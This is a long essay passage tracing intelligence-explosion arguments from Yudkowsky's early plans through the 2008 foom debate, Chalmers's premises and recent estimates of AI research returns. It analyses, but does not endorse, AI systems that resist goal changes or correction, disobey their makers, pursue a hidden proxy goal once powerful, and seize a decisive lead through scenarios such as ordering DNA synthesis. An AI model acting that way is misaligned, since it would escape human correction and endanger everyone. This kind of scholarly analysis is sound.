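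Under the plan, a nonprofit would raise money and finally run the "Last Program" on rented supercomputers. Yudkowsky had dropped an earlier idea of running it across the internet because that would attract regulation and protest. He hoped politicians would take no interest, but was prepared to oppose or evade any rules they made.

Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000. He had planned it to get the machine built, whereas Good had asked for an association to deal with the machine's dangers. The institute later changed its purpose. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

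### Why control seemed unnecessary

Yudkowsky left control out of the plan because he thought it was neither possible nor needed, a case he argued most fully in *Singularity Analysis*. He held that moral questions are "questions of truth", so a mind good enough at finding truths would discover what is right and act on it. A seed AI would rewrite itself many times, and in each version the goals with sound reasons behind them would support one another, while goals that somebody had merely put in would look arbitrary. Once an arbitrary goal had faded, it would never come back. He saw an 85 per cent chance that, beyond some point, the rational goals were certain to prevail.

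If this is right, Good's conditions are pointless, because serving human beings and being docile would both be among the arbitrary goals. Yudkowsky rated it "very slightly plausible" that a superintelligence might keep goals that people had programmed into it. He added that this was "incredibly dangerous and must not be tried", but three years later he was working out how to program such goals.

Yudkowsky did not expect the right goals to be convenient for people. He wrote that our fate depended mainly on whether superintelligences needed atoms and whether they considered humans valuable. If they needed atoms and did not value humans, "we're dead". He saw excellent arguments on both sides, which changed from month to month. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he admitted that he had once taken "the Powers will be ethical" to mean that he would survive. He was still sure they would be ethical,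 but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart. He wanted the Singularity anyway, and wrote that the chance of a dark outcome could be anywhere from 0 to 90 per cent without much affecting his dedication.

Moravec had also been willing to see machines replace people, but he valued the human culture they would carry on, whereas Yudkowsky valued whatever the superintelligence found to be right. Yudkowsky reasoned that if nothing is right or wrong, no choice is better than any other, so that possibility can be left out of the calculation. In every other case, he thought, a superintelligence will find out what matters and do it. This argument works only if a superintelligence that finds out what matters will also act on it. Good's 1982 suggestion of asking a machine to solve philosophical problems was more cautious, because people would still decide whether to follow the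 machine's advice.

### Friendly AI in 2001

In a version of *The Singularitarian Principles* (1999) revised on 19 April 2001, Yudkowsky recalled once being certain that "superintelligent meant super-ethical" and that this would mean kindness and love. He still thought the first part was probably true, but he now marked the second "unknown" and wrote that "the invention of Friendly AI" had complicated things a bit. He continued to refuse any hope for humanity that went against the ultimate good.

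Two months later the institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, dated 15 June 2001. Yudkowsky defined *Friendly AI* as the production of actions that benefit people and do not harm them, in any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition also covers AIs "perhaps far beyond" that level. A designer may not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, since such a solution would fail once the AI improved. The designer should also assume that nobody can contain the AI by force. Yudkowsky called this assumption "conservative" in an engineer's sense, because a design that works without containment will still work if containment turns out to be effective.

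Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller could find out which side causes fewer accidents and send the cars there, without having to choose between the parties. The example shows how a machine could give people what they want without taking their instructions too literally, but it works because the two parties share an aim. If one party valued speed and the other valued lives, learning more about traffic would not settle the dispute.

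Sceptics liked to describe an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and turns the whole solar system into computers to do it. Yudkowsky answered that the story is alarming only because everyone who hears it can tell that this would be unfriendly, and that designers might not need to compromise if an AI could fully understand how people make that judgement. But an AI could understand that people would object and still go ahead, if its only goal was to solve the problem.

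### What changed his mind

Yudkowsky later described his change of mind in a series of blog posts. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he warned that he was unsure of the order and years of the important events, and that people who had been there had already corrected him once. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he placed the decisive moment in late 2002. A commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* thought that most of the change had happened about a year earlier. The texts from 2001 show that he already had doubts by then, so the moment he remembered was probably the last step of a gradual change.

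By his own account, Yudkowsky had supported Friendly AI in 2001 mainly as a precaution. He did not know whether a superintelligence could devote itself to turning everything it could reach into paperclips. He found his answer while writing a science fiction story about a mindless device that forced a chosen outcome to happen. Comparing the device with human intelligence and natural selection, he saw that each of the three pushed the future into a small part of the range of possible futures. He called anything that does this an *optimization process*.

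He now pictured such a process as having two separate parts, a model that predicts which actions lead to which outcomes and a utility function that scores the outcomes. The machine takes the action whose predicted outcome scores highest. Making the machine more intelligent improves its predictions and lets it consider more actions, but does not change how it scores outcomes. For example, if programmers reverse the scores a chess program gives to positions, it will use the same skill to try to lose. Searching further ahead will make it better at losing, but will not change its goal to winning.

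A machine's ability to reach goals therefore does not determine what its goals are, a claim Bostrom later named the orthogonality thesis. The 1998 argument fails because it assumes that a machine that finds out what is right will do it. Even if there are moral truths and the machine learns all of them, they are further facts in its model of the world, and its utility function need not give them any weight. To defend the older view, one has to hold that no mind can understand what is right without being moved to do it. But people sometimes do what they believe is wrong, and it is hard to see why a machine could not do the same.

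Yudkowsky also had to explain why arbitrary goals would not fade as the AI rewrote itself. His later answer was that a mind judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to be killed. Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI would refuse to change its goals for the same reason. It would protect a goal its designers had put in by accident just as strongly as one they thought admirable.

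This second argument is less secure than the first. In a comment on the 2008 post, a reader named Roko pointed out that not every mind has a fixed utility function, and said he saw no evidence that minds acquire one by modifying themselves. Yudkowsky agreed that humans, at least, do not have one. A machine with muddled or conflicting goals might let them drift. But this would not restore Yudkowsky's old hope, because drifting goals have no particular tendency to move towards what is good for people.

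Yudkowsky later concluded that the AI he had designed in 1997 would "pointlessly wipe out the human species". It would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. He did not say why, but the interim meaning of life may explain it. A machine that has not yet found its true purpose has reason to collect things that would help with any purpose, and if there is no true purpose to find, it keeps collecting them.

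### Stopping

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had argued for going "forward at full speed" partly because he had never really believed that the Singularity itself could go wrong. He had accepted that nanotechnology might destroy humanity first, but he thought that if people survived that long, the result would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". He now decided that the only safe rule for someone as ignorant as he had been was not to proceed until he knew "positively that the ground is safe". Being more careful than rival projects was not enough, since even the most careful project might be too careless.

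Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, thought this strategy was risky. He commented that anyone who tried to make an AI friendly without a concrete design for the AI would probably miss something important. He also expected solving friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful machine, so people who solved it before building their AI were unlikely to finish first. Another reader replied that nobody benefits from reaching a bad outcome sooner.

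Both have a point, but how strong each point is depends on how likely other catastrophes are. Suppose that a machine built today has an even chance of turning out well, and that each year before the machine is finished there is a 1 per cent chance that some other catastrophe destroys humanity. Waiting ten years then carries a risk of about 10 per cent, and the wait is worthwhile if the extra work raises the chance of a good machine above about 55 per cent. If the yearly risk is 10 per cent, humanity has only a 35 per cent chance of lasting the ten years, and waiting would be worse even if the extra work made a good machine certain. The younger Yudkowsky had in effect set the chance of a good machine at 100 per cent, by whatever standard of good the machine discovered, and on that assumption no delay is worthwhile. Legg's objection is different, because it concerns the possibility that somebody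 else builds the machine during the ten years, which would cut short the time for extra work.

### Friendly and docile

After his reversal Yudkowsky held that the goals of the first mind able to improve itself might determine the whole future of intelligence originating on Earth. Such a mind would keep its goals, become far more capable than anyone who wanted to change them, and build its successors to share them. People therefore had to get the goals right before it began improving itself. In the *Principles* he had called it a mistake to think that the first group to develop the technology would control the universe, because forces on that scale would affect all humans alike. He still did not think that the builders' nationality or politics would matter much, but he thought it was important that they understand the goals they were putting in.

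This is closest to the earliest of Good's conditions, the "aim of serving human beings" that in 1959 he wanted people to give the machines. Both concern the machine's goals, but Good gave the aim one sentence and did not ask whether it would last, whereas an AI counts as Friendly only if its aim survives every round of self-improvement. Good had expected the machines to design their successors on principles he could not guess. Yudkowsky answered that the principles could change freely as long as the goal stayed the same.

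Docility protects people differently, by letting them correct the machine after they have built it, even if its other goals are slightly wrong. But a docile machine is only as safe as the people it obeys. A Friendly AI might disobey its makers for good reasons, which would protect everyone else from a bad or foolish programmer. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that a truly perfect one would do the Friendly thing "even if all programmers get the Friendly action wrong". But a machine with the wrong goals may also resist correction, just as Gandhi refuses the pill, and the two kinds of disobedience could look much the same from the outside.

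Yudkowsky saw part of this problem in 2001. He required a real Friendly AI to be sensitive to its programmers' intentions, including when they intended it to stop depending on them. Such a machine would accept correction early on because it knew that its makers might have made mistakes. This brings back something like docility as one of the machine's own goals. It relies less on luck than Good's version, because the designers build in the willingness to be corrected instead of hoping the machine will have it.

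### What to ask for

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) discusses what people might want a Friendly AI to do if they already had the technical knowledge to build one. He proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown further together. It should act where those wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. He did not want programmers to write down a list of values, because their list would contain the moral mistakes of their time.

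The Dexters and Sinisters would benefit from this arrangement. They would agree about the roads once they knew the facts, so the AI could act on what they would then want, even though they are fighting now. If one party really cared more about speed than about lives, the two parties' improved wishes might never agree, and the AI would have to leave the matter alone. How much such an AI could do therefore depends on how many human disagreements come from ignorance and how many from differences in values, which nobody knows. People also might not recognise the improved wishes as their own.

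The proposal keeps part of the hope Yudkowsky had in 1996, that a machine would find out something about value that people do not know. But the machine would now look for a fact about human beings, and would do so because its programmers told it to. Good's 1982 proposal relied on examples of behaviour that people already called ethical. Yudkowsky's machine would also work out what people would say about those examples if they understood them better. This may correct some of their errors, but the programmers would still have to define "better".

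### The danger of thinking one understands

Yudkowsky set out the mature version of his argument in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. He circulated a draft dated 31 August 2006. In it, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". He argued that few people would press a button they knew would destroy the world, but they might press one they wrongly believed did something else.

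He thought people were especially likely to make this mistake about minds, because they predict what others will do by imagining themselves in their place. This works between humans because their brains are much alike, but possible minds vary far more, and any two AI designs might differ more than a person and a petunia. He illustrated the error with old magazine covers on which an insect-like monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. A giant insect would have no reason to find her attractive. An artist might reply that an advanced insect would re-engineer itself to prefer soft skin, but an insect that likes hard shells would not want to change that preference. The artist's reply has the same fault as Yudkowsky's own 1998 essay, which he did not mention. Both assume that a mind will change its tastes to suit ours, or to suit the truth, and that the change is an improvement.

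Yudkowsky argued that even though minds vary so much, the builders of an AI need only one design whose behaviour they can predict, not a theory of how every possible AI would behave. He compared them to bridge engineers, who cannot say whether an arbitrary heap of steel will carry a thirty-ton lorry, but who choose a design they understand and leave a margin for error. This is also his answer to Vinge's claim that the future after the Singularity is unknowable.

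In the chapter, Yudkowsky retells a story, which he warns in the notes may be apocryphal, about an army that trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network did well on the army's photographs but failed in use. The pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learnt to recognise the weather. Good had suspected the perceptron of a similar failure, but Yudkowsky applied the point to goals. A machine trained to please people might learn some other target that coincided with pleasing them during training, and pursue it once it was powerful enough to reach that target without pleasing them.

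Yudkowsky expected disaster to come from researchers who accumulated working algorithms without knowing why the whole system worked, and who only vaguely believed it would be friendly. He thought ignorance was not fatal as long as people knew they were ignorant. In the same passage he compared early hopes for neural networks trained by backpropagation, a method that adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors, to alchemy. That comparison has not held up as a judgement of what such networks could achieve, since today's leading AI systems are trained this way. But their success makes his warning more relevant, because their makers choose the training but learn much about the resulting system only by testing it.

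### Three schools

By 2007 people were using the word "singularity" for several different ideas. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, separated them on the institute's blog and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up. | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely. | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
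| Event Horizon | Minds smarter than humans will make the future stranger than most science fiction. | Nobody can predict anything about the future after such minds exist. | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still. | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and superintelligence follows quickly. | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

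The three core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong claims conflict. A forecast that extends the present rate of progress in computing to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, is one that the strong Event Horizon claim rules out. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, in which progress after that point runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. Kurzweil, an inventor whom Reason (2007) called the best-known member of the first school, expected the Singularity before 2050 and did not expect AIs to take over the world. He could therefore use the word "Singularity", as Yudkowsky did, for a future in which Yudkowsky's main worry hardly arose.

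The division is useful, though it makes Vinge look more consistent than he was. Yudkowsky placed him under Event Horizon, but Vinge had also argued for a runaway and had retreated from the strong claim in 1998. Yudkowsky's own first essay would have been hard to place, because it began with the regular doubling of computer speeds, argued that this would become an explosion, and concluded that life afterwards was not worth discussing.

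Yudkowsky could not have kept that last conclusion and worked on Friendly AI, but the work needed only a limited kind of prediction, that a machine with a given goal would tend to achieve it by whatever means it found. The strong claim of his own school is that each improvement sets off more than one other, meaning that *k* is above 1. He defended this claim against Hanson in 2008 but had still not shown it to be true of any real system, and in a 2013 report he still treated the returns on intelligence as an open problem.

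## Would one machine pull ahead? The debate from 2008

A value of *k* above 1 would mean an intelligence explosion, but not necessarily a decisive transition. A decisive transition also requires one system or project to get far ahead of all the others before they can respond.

An explosion makes such a lead easier to get. Suppose a rival is always three months behind the leader. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as the rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) lists this widening gap among the dangers of letting AI systems build their successors. But a rival that could copy or buy what the leader had found would not stay three months behind.

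Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether one machine would pull ahead in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) republished the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

### A company that keeps its tools to itself

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp. It picks a set of tools that can improve one another and spends millions on rounds of mutual improvement. It keeps the results secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson agreed that tools do improve one another. But he thought favourable bursts of improvement usually ran out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance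 of succeeding.

The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people make better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that it would have made much difference if Engelbart had seen modern software. He argued that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

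Suppose there are a thousand such insights, and each makes tools 1 per cent better. Together they make tools about 21,000 times better. A team that works alone and finds a hundred of them makes its tools only 2.7 times better. If UberTool used everything that other people published and kept its own hundred insights secret, its tools would be 2.7 times better than everyone else's. That lead would make it a very successful business but would not let it take over the world. A team could get much further ahead if a few large insights mattered more than the small ones, and Hanson included this possibility in a list of factors that widen the gap between competitors.

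Other factors on the list, such as leaks, shared standards and the need to buy from one another, narrow the gap. Hanson thought these had grown stronger over time. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas the gains from farming and industry were much less one-sided, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. In 1998 he had forecast that machine intelligence would make the world economy double every one to twelve months, so he could accept growth almost as startling as Good's explosion and still reject the decisive transition.

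The historical pattern is suggestive, but it rests on very few cases. Farmers and factory owners also had much the same brains as the people they displaced, so their history may be a poor guide to competition between unequal minds. Yudkowsky thought farming did not belong on the list because it "sets too low a standard".

### Recursion and the uranium pile

Yudkowsky added a factor he called "recursivity", meaning the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs. Engelbart's team scores low on this because the mouse made its members' work easier, but they still had to think with the brains they started with. An AI that rewrites its own code improves the system that makes the improvements. Yudkowsky thought that recursivity and the advantages that build up for an early winner together explained "human brains taking over but Doug Engelbart failing to do so". Hanson replied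 that he did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

They also disagreed about the word "unfriendly". Hanson had used it for a competitor that severely dominated the others. Yudkowsky objected that a mind more powerful than any other could still be Friendly if its goals were good, and Hanson changed his wording. A large lead doesn't show what the leader's goals are, though it does make them more important.

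Whether recursion produces an explosion depends on the size of *k*. With a *k* of 0.9, the total never exceeds ten improvements, counting the first, while with a *k* of 1.1 it grows without limit. After five rounds the totals are 4.1 and 6.1, but after fifty they are 9.9 and about 1,160. People who watched only the early rounds might not be able to tell which case they were in.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) illustrated the point with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in a Chicago rackets court. On 2 December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi had a control rod pulled out until *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to, reached 1.0006. The number of neutrons then doubled every two minutes until Fermi's team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes.

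The doubling was slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Doubling takes about 1,155 rounds when *k* is 1.0006, and the late neutrons stretched the average round from roughly a ten-thousandth of a second to a tenth of a second. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a runaway therefore depends on the length of each round as well as on *k*. For AI, the length of a round is the time it takes to design, train and test a successor.

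Yudkowsky said that he did not mean this as an argument by analogy. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate that the pile would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers, and nobody could do a similar calculation for a self-improving AI. AI is also harder to control because, unlike uranium, it might look for a way round whatever was slowing it down.

### Chalmers's three premises

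In 2010 Chalmers restated Good's argument so that critics could say exactly which part they rejected. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long, meaning within centuries.
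2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers offered two main arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and engineers will eventually be able to emulate it closely. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

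The second premise depends on whether people make AI by what he called an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer is not clearly extendible either, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is probably extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

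The third premise is Good's runaway. To support it, Chalmers needed a *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the designers of the first. If the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, no machine is ever more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than those designers.

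Chalmers supported the thesis with examples rather than measurements. He suggested that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person is fairly small, but that it can be the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. The example shows that a small difference can matter a great deal once, but not that the next one would matter as much. Turing also relied on the work of many other people. Chalmers considered a failure of proportionality perhaps the most promising objection to his argument. He later expressed "a mild disappointment" that none of the 27 authors who commented on his paper had concentrated on it.

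He also pointed out that the argument needs some ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, rather than a single quantity called intelligence. It also needs a link between that ability and the ones people care about, such as science. Without the link, programs might become ever better at writing programs while science and other fields changed little. Good's claim that people would no longer need to invent depends on such links, because it requires an explosion in nearly every kind of inventing.

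All three premises hold only "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers meant things that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war could do this, or people might decide not to build the machines, or others might stop them. He thought the most likely defeater was a lack of motivation. At the West Point military academy, he raised the possibility of a government ban, and the consensus was that the United States would not impose one, for fear that a foreign power would build the machines first.

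Diminishing returns are not a defeater, because they would make the third premise false. The conclusion also leaves open how many superintelligent machines there will be. Chalmers thought that one AI+ determined to create its successors might make an explosion inevitable if it came first, but that other AI+ systems might be able to control it if they already existed. So even his argument for the explosion depends in part on which machine is ahead.

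### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In a 2013 report, Yudkowsky reframed the dispute as a question about the returns on *cognitive reinvestment*, in which an AI uses its intelligence to get larger or faster hardware, or better algorithms, and so becomes more intelligent. He described three possibilities for how large these returns could be.

In an "intelligence fizzle", returns grow only with the logarithm of the effort. An AI that puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself gets back 6.908 units. If it reinvests those as well, the return rises to 6.915, and after that it hardly changes. A million von Neumanns would achieve only slightly more than one von Neumann, and would not be worth building.

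In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as Yudkowsky thought it roughly was for the world economy. AIs gradually take over more of the world's work and growth speeds up, but each AI contributes only a tiny part of the total. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

Yudkowsky argued for the third possibility, an explosion, and drew on human evolution. If each gain in intelligence were much harder than the last, evolution should have needed far longer to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not need ten times as long. People then invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its discoveries to do both.

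The first part of this argument is reasonable. Evolution did not become a better designer as our ancestors became cleverer, so if a designer of constant ability made steady progress, one that kept improving should progress faster. But nobody has a unit for measuring the two gains, and Yudkowsky called his summary "incredibly oversimplified". Evolution may also have had an easy way to increase intelligence, such as growing a larger brain, that isn't available to a machine whose owners have already bought all the hardware they can.

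In Yudkowsky's scenario for the explosion, the AI also gains a decisive lead. It rewrites its software, takes over more computers, works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make the molecules within days. It soon has its own molecular factories. Returns on reinvestment explain the start of this scenario, but the rest requires the AI to find a technology it can build quickly and nobody else has. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its curve of returns, so that historical evidence could rule some out.

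### Intelligence outside the brain

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, attacked an earlier step in the argument in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence is always tied to a situation. A human mind works well in a human body, among other people and in a human culture, but might be useless elsewhere. He also argued that most of our intelligence lies outside our brains, in language, books, tools and institutions. No individual has ever designed something more intelligent than a person, and he thought that if anything did, it would be civilisation as a whole. A machine that could replace one clever individual would not necessarily be able to replace civilisation.

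This strengthens the objection to Good's first inference, that a machine cleverer than any one person need not outdo the many people who built it. But machines can also work collectively. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many researchers one AI company could in effect run. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) a day, and a model produces about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. Dividing the two gives about 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. Such a workforce could also read the books that people have already written.

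Chollet also argued that science already improves itself by producing better research tools, yet it advances at a roughly steady pace while the resources going into it grow exponentially. If that is the right way to measure progress, science is close to Yudkowsky's fizzle. But better AI software lets the same computers do more research, whereas scientific discoveries do not quickly produce more scientists. The conclusion also depends on how progress is measured. Chalmers noted that explosive growth can disappear on a logarithmic scale, and there is no agreed scale for the importance of a discovery.

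The philosopher David Thorstad concentrated on Good's second inference, the runaway. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that the hypothesis relies on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes the case for scepticism. The version published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024 divides the hypothesis into a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this will cause a break in human history. The quantity Thorstad considers is the general intelligence of artificial agents. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, and that a process with many necessary parts is limited by its slowest part.

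Both obstacles are real. Chan and colleagues report that hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed substantially more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress. But diminishing returns do not rule out an explosion, because a self-improving system also gains labour. Progress speeds up whenever the workforce grows faster than the work each improvement requires. Thorstad's objection therefore shows that Good and Chalmers needed a numerical estimate of how these two growth rates compare, which they had not supplied when Thorstad first wrote.

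### Measuring the returns

Economists now call this number the returns to research effort, or *r*. It is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and software twice as good does the work of twice as many researchers. Progress then accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. This makes *r* much like Yudkowsky's *k*, except that an *r* below 1 gives ever slower growth instead of a fixed limit.

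Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, did this for several fields of AI, using the number of people publishing in a field as a measure of effort. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses an estimate from computer vision in a simulation where research labour grows with software while computing power stays constant. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds an estimate based mainly on the computing power needed to run a model at a given level of performance, and collects the others:

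| Field or measure | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Cost of running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision (Forethought) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1. The estimates come from years when computing power was growing fast. Some of the progress attributed to research may have depended on that growth, in which case *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of computers. But most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and including them would raise *r*. Ho and Whitfill say that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise, and call for experiments.

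Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if the central estimates continued to hold. They average Ho and Whitfill's figures for three fields and assume that software quality first doubles in 4.5 months. Each later doubling would then take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that AI does all the research and that nothing else slows it down.

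Tadepalli drops the assumption that AI does all the research, and rejects the idea that enough weak researchers can replace one strong one. If they could, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI to become efficient fast enough to supply more and more labour from the same computers, and capable fast enough that the tasks only people can do don't hold up progress.

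For efficiency, Tadepalli gets the 1.07 in the table. Each year, models became about 2.5 times as efficient, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. For capability he gets 3.45, using data from the evaluation group METR on how long a task AI can complete. In this calculation, each doubling of that length automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. Both figures have to be above 1, and both are, though efficiency only barely. When he varied the inputs within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations, but he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of cases, so the supply of AI labour looks more likely to stop an explosion than the remaining human tasks do.

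In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. They quote Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and reply that it may not if ideas become harder to find or a bottleneck appears. They measure capability with an index that combines many benchmarks. Gaining one point on the index requires algorithms that are roughly 15 per cent better, and they put the return to research at about 1. Each extra point therefore has to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself.

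Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Staff at the company estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, which comes to 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely too high. On these figures, the loop was not yet self-sustaining during that period. But they also think the gain per point is rising, so its recent value could be much closer to the threshold than the average for the whole period.

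They add a distinction much like the one Chalmers drew between abilities. AI might get better quickly at improving algorithms, where a program can check the result, but improve more slowly at work that needs other data or experience. Good's runaway would then happen in a narrow field, and people would still have a great deal to invent. Bottlenecks can appear even within that field. If two processes each use half the computing power and AI improves only one of them, the whole can never become more than twice as efficient.

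### Whether computing power sets the limit

AI research also needs computers for experiments. Tadepalli's model covers only the computers that run AI researchers, so it does not show whether a shortage of experiments would stop them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They examined how far each company shifted towards using more computing power per researcher when computing power became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A large shift suggests that researchers can replace computing power, so extra AI researchers could make up for having fewer experiments.

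The size of the shift gives an *elasticity of substitution*. Above 1, labour can replace computing power well enough for an explosion to be possible. Below 1, a shortage of computing power eventually limits progress. Whitfill and Wu's first model gave 2.58. For their second, they counted how many experiments a company could afford at nearly the size of its largest models. Such experiments become more expensive as the models grow. This gave −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more researchers are no use without more experiments.

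The data do not show which of the two models is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, leaving 10 per cent for final training runs. The two sources may define these categories differently, and a constant error in the ratio would not affect the result, but a change in the ratio over the years would. The second model also depends on how well small experiments predict what will work at full size, and better researchers might improve those predictions.

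Even a strict limit could allow a large acceleration. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers a standard formula with an elasticity of about 0.83. Under this formula, software would improve at most about 30 times as fast as today, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. That rules out the unlimited runaway Good described, but a year of progress would still take only 12 days.

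The time each round takes also limits growth. In Solomonoff's model growth reaches infinity at a definite date, but Ord shows that this requires the length of each round to shrink towards zero. Training runs can now take three months or more, and if that never changed there would be only about four rounds a year. Good's explosion does not need a mathematical singularity, though, because growth can be faster than any exponential and still remain finite. In one of Ord's examples, the exponent itself grows exponentially.

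### From a fast machine to a decisive lead

These estimates don't show that one project would pull ahead, since *r* could be above 1 for everyone, but they do show how much a given delay might come to matter. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the best openly available models are about four months behind the best private ones. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, that delay makes the private models about 1.9 times as good. If progress were ten times as fast, the same four months would make them about 470 times as good.

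This supports Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate more than Hanson's, but only if the delay stays the same. The leaks Hanson described could shorten the delay a great deal in software, where an idea can be explained in a sentence and a finished model can be copied as a file. An intelligence explosion must also end at some physical limit, which a rival four months behind would reach four months later. The lead would therefore be temporary unless its holder used those months to stop everyone else from catching up, which is roughly what Bostrom meant by a decisive strategic advantage.

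## Bostrom's synthesis, 1998 to 2014

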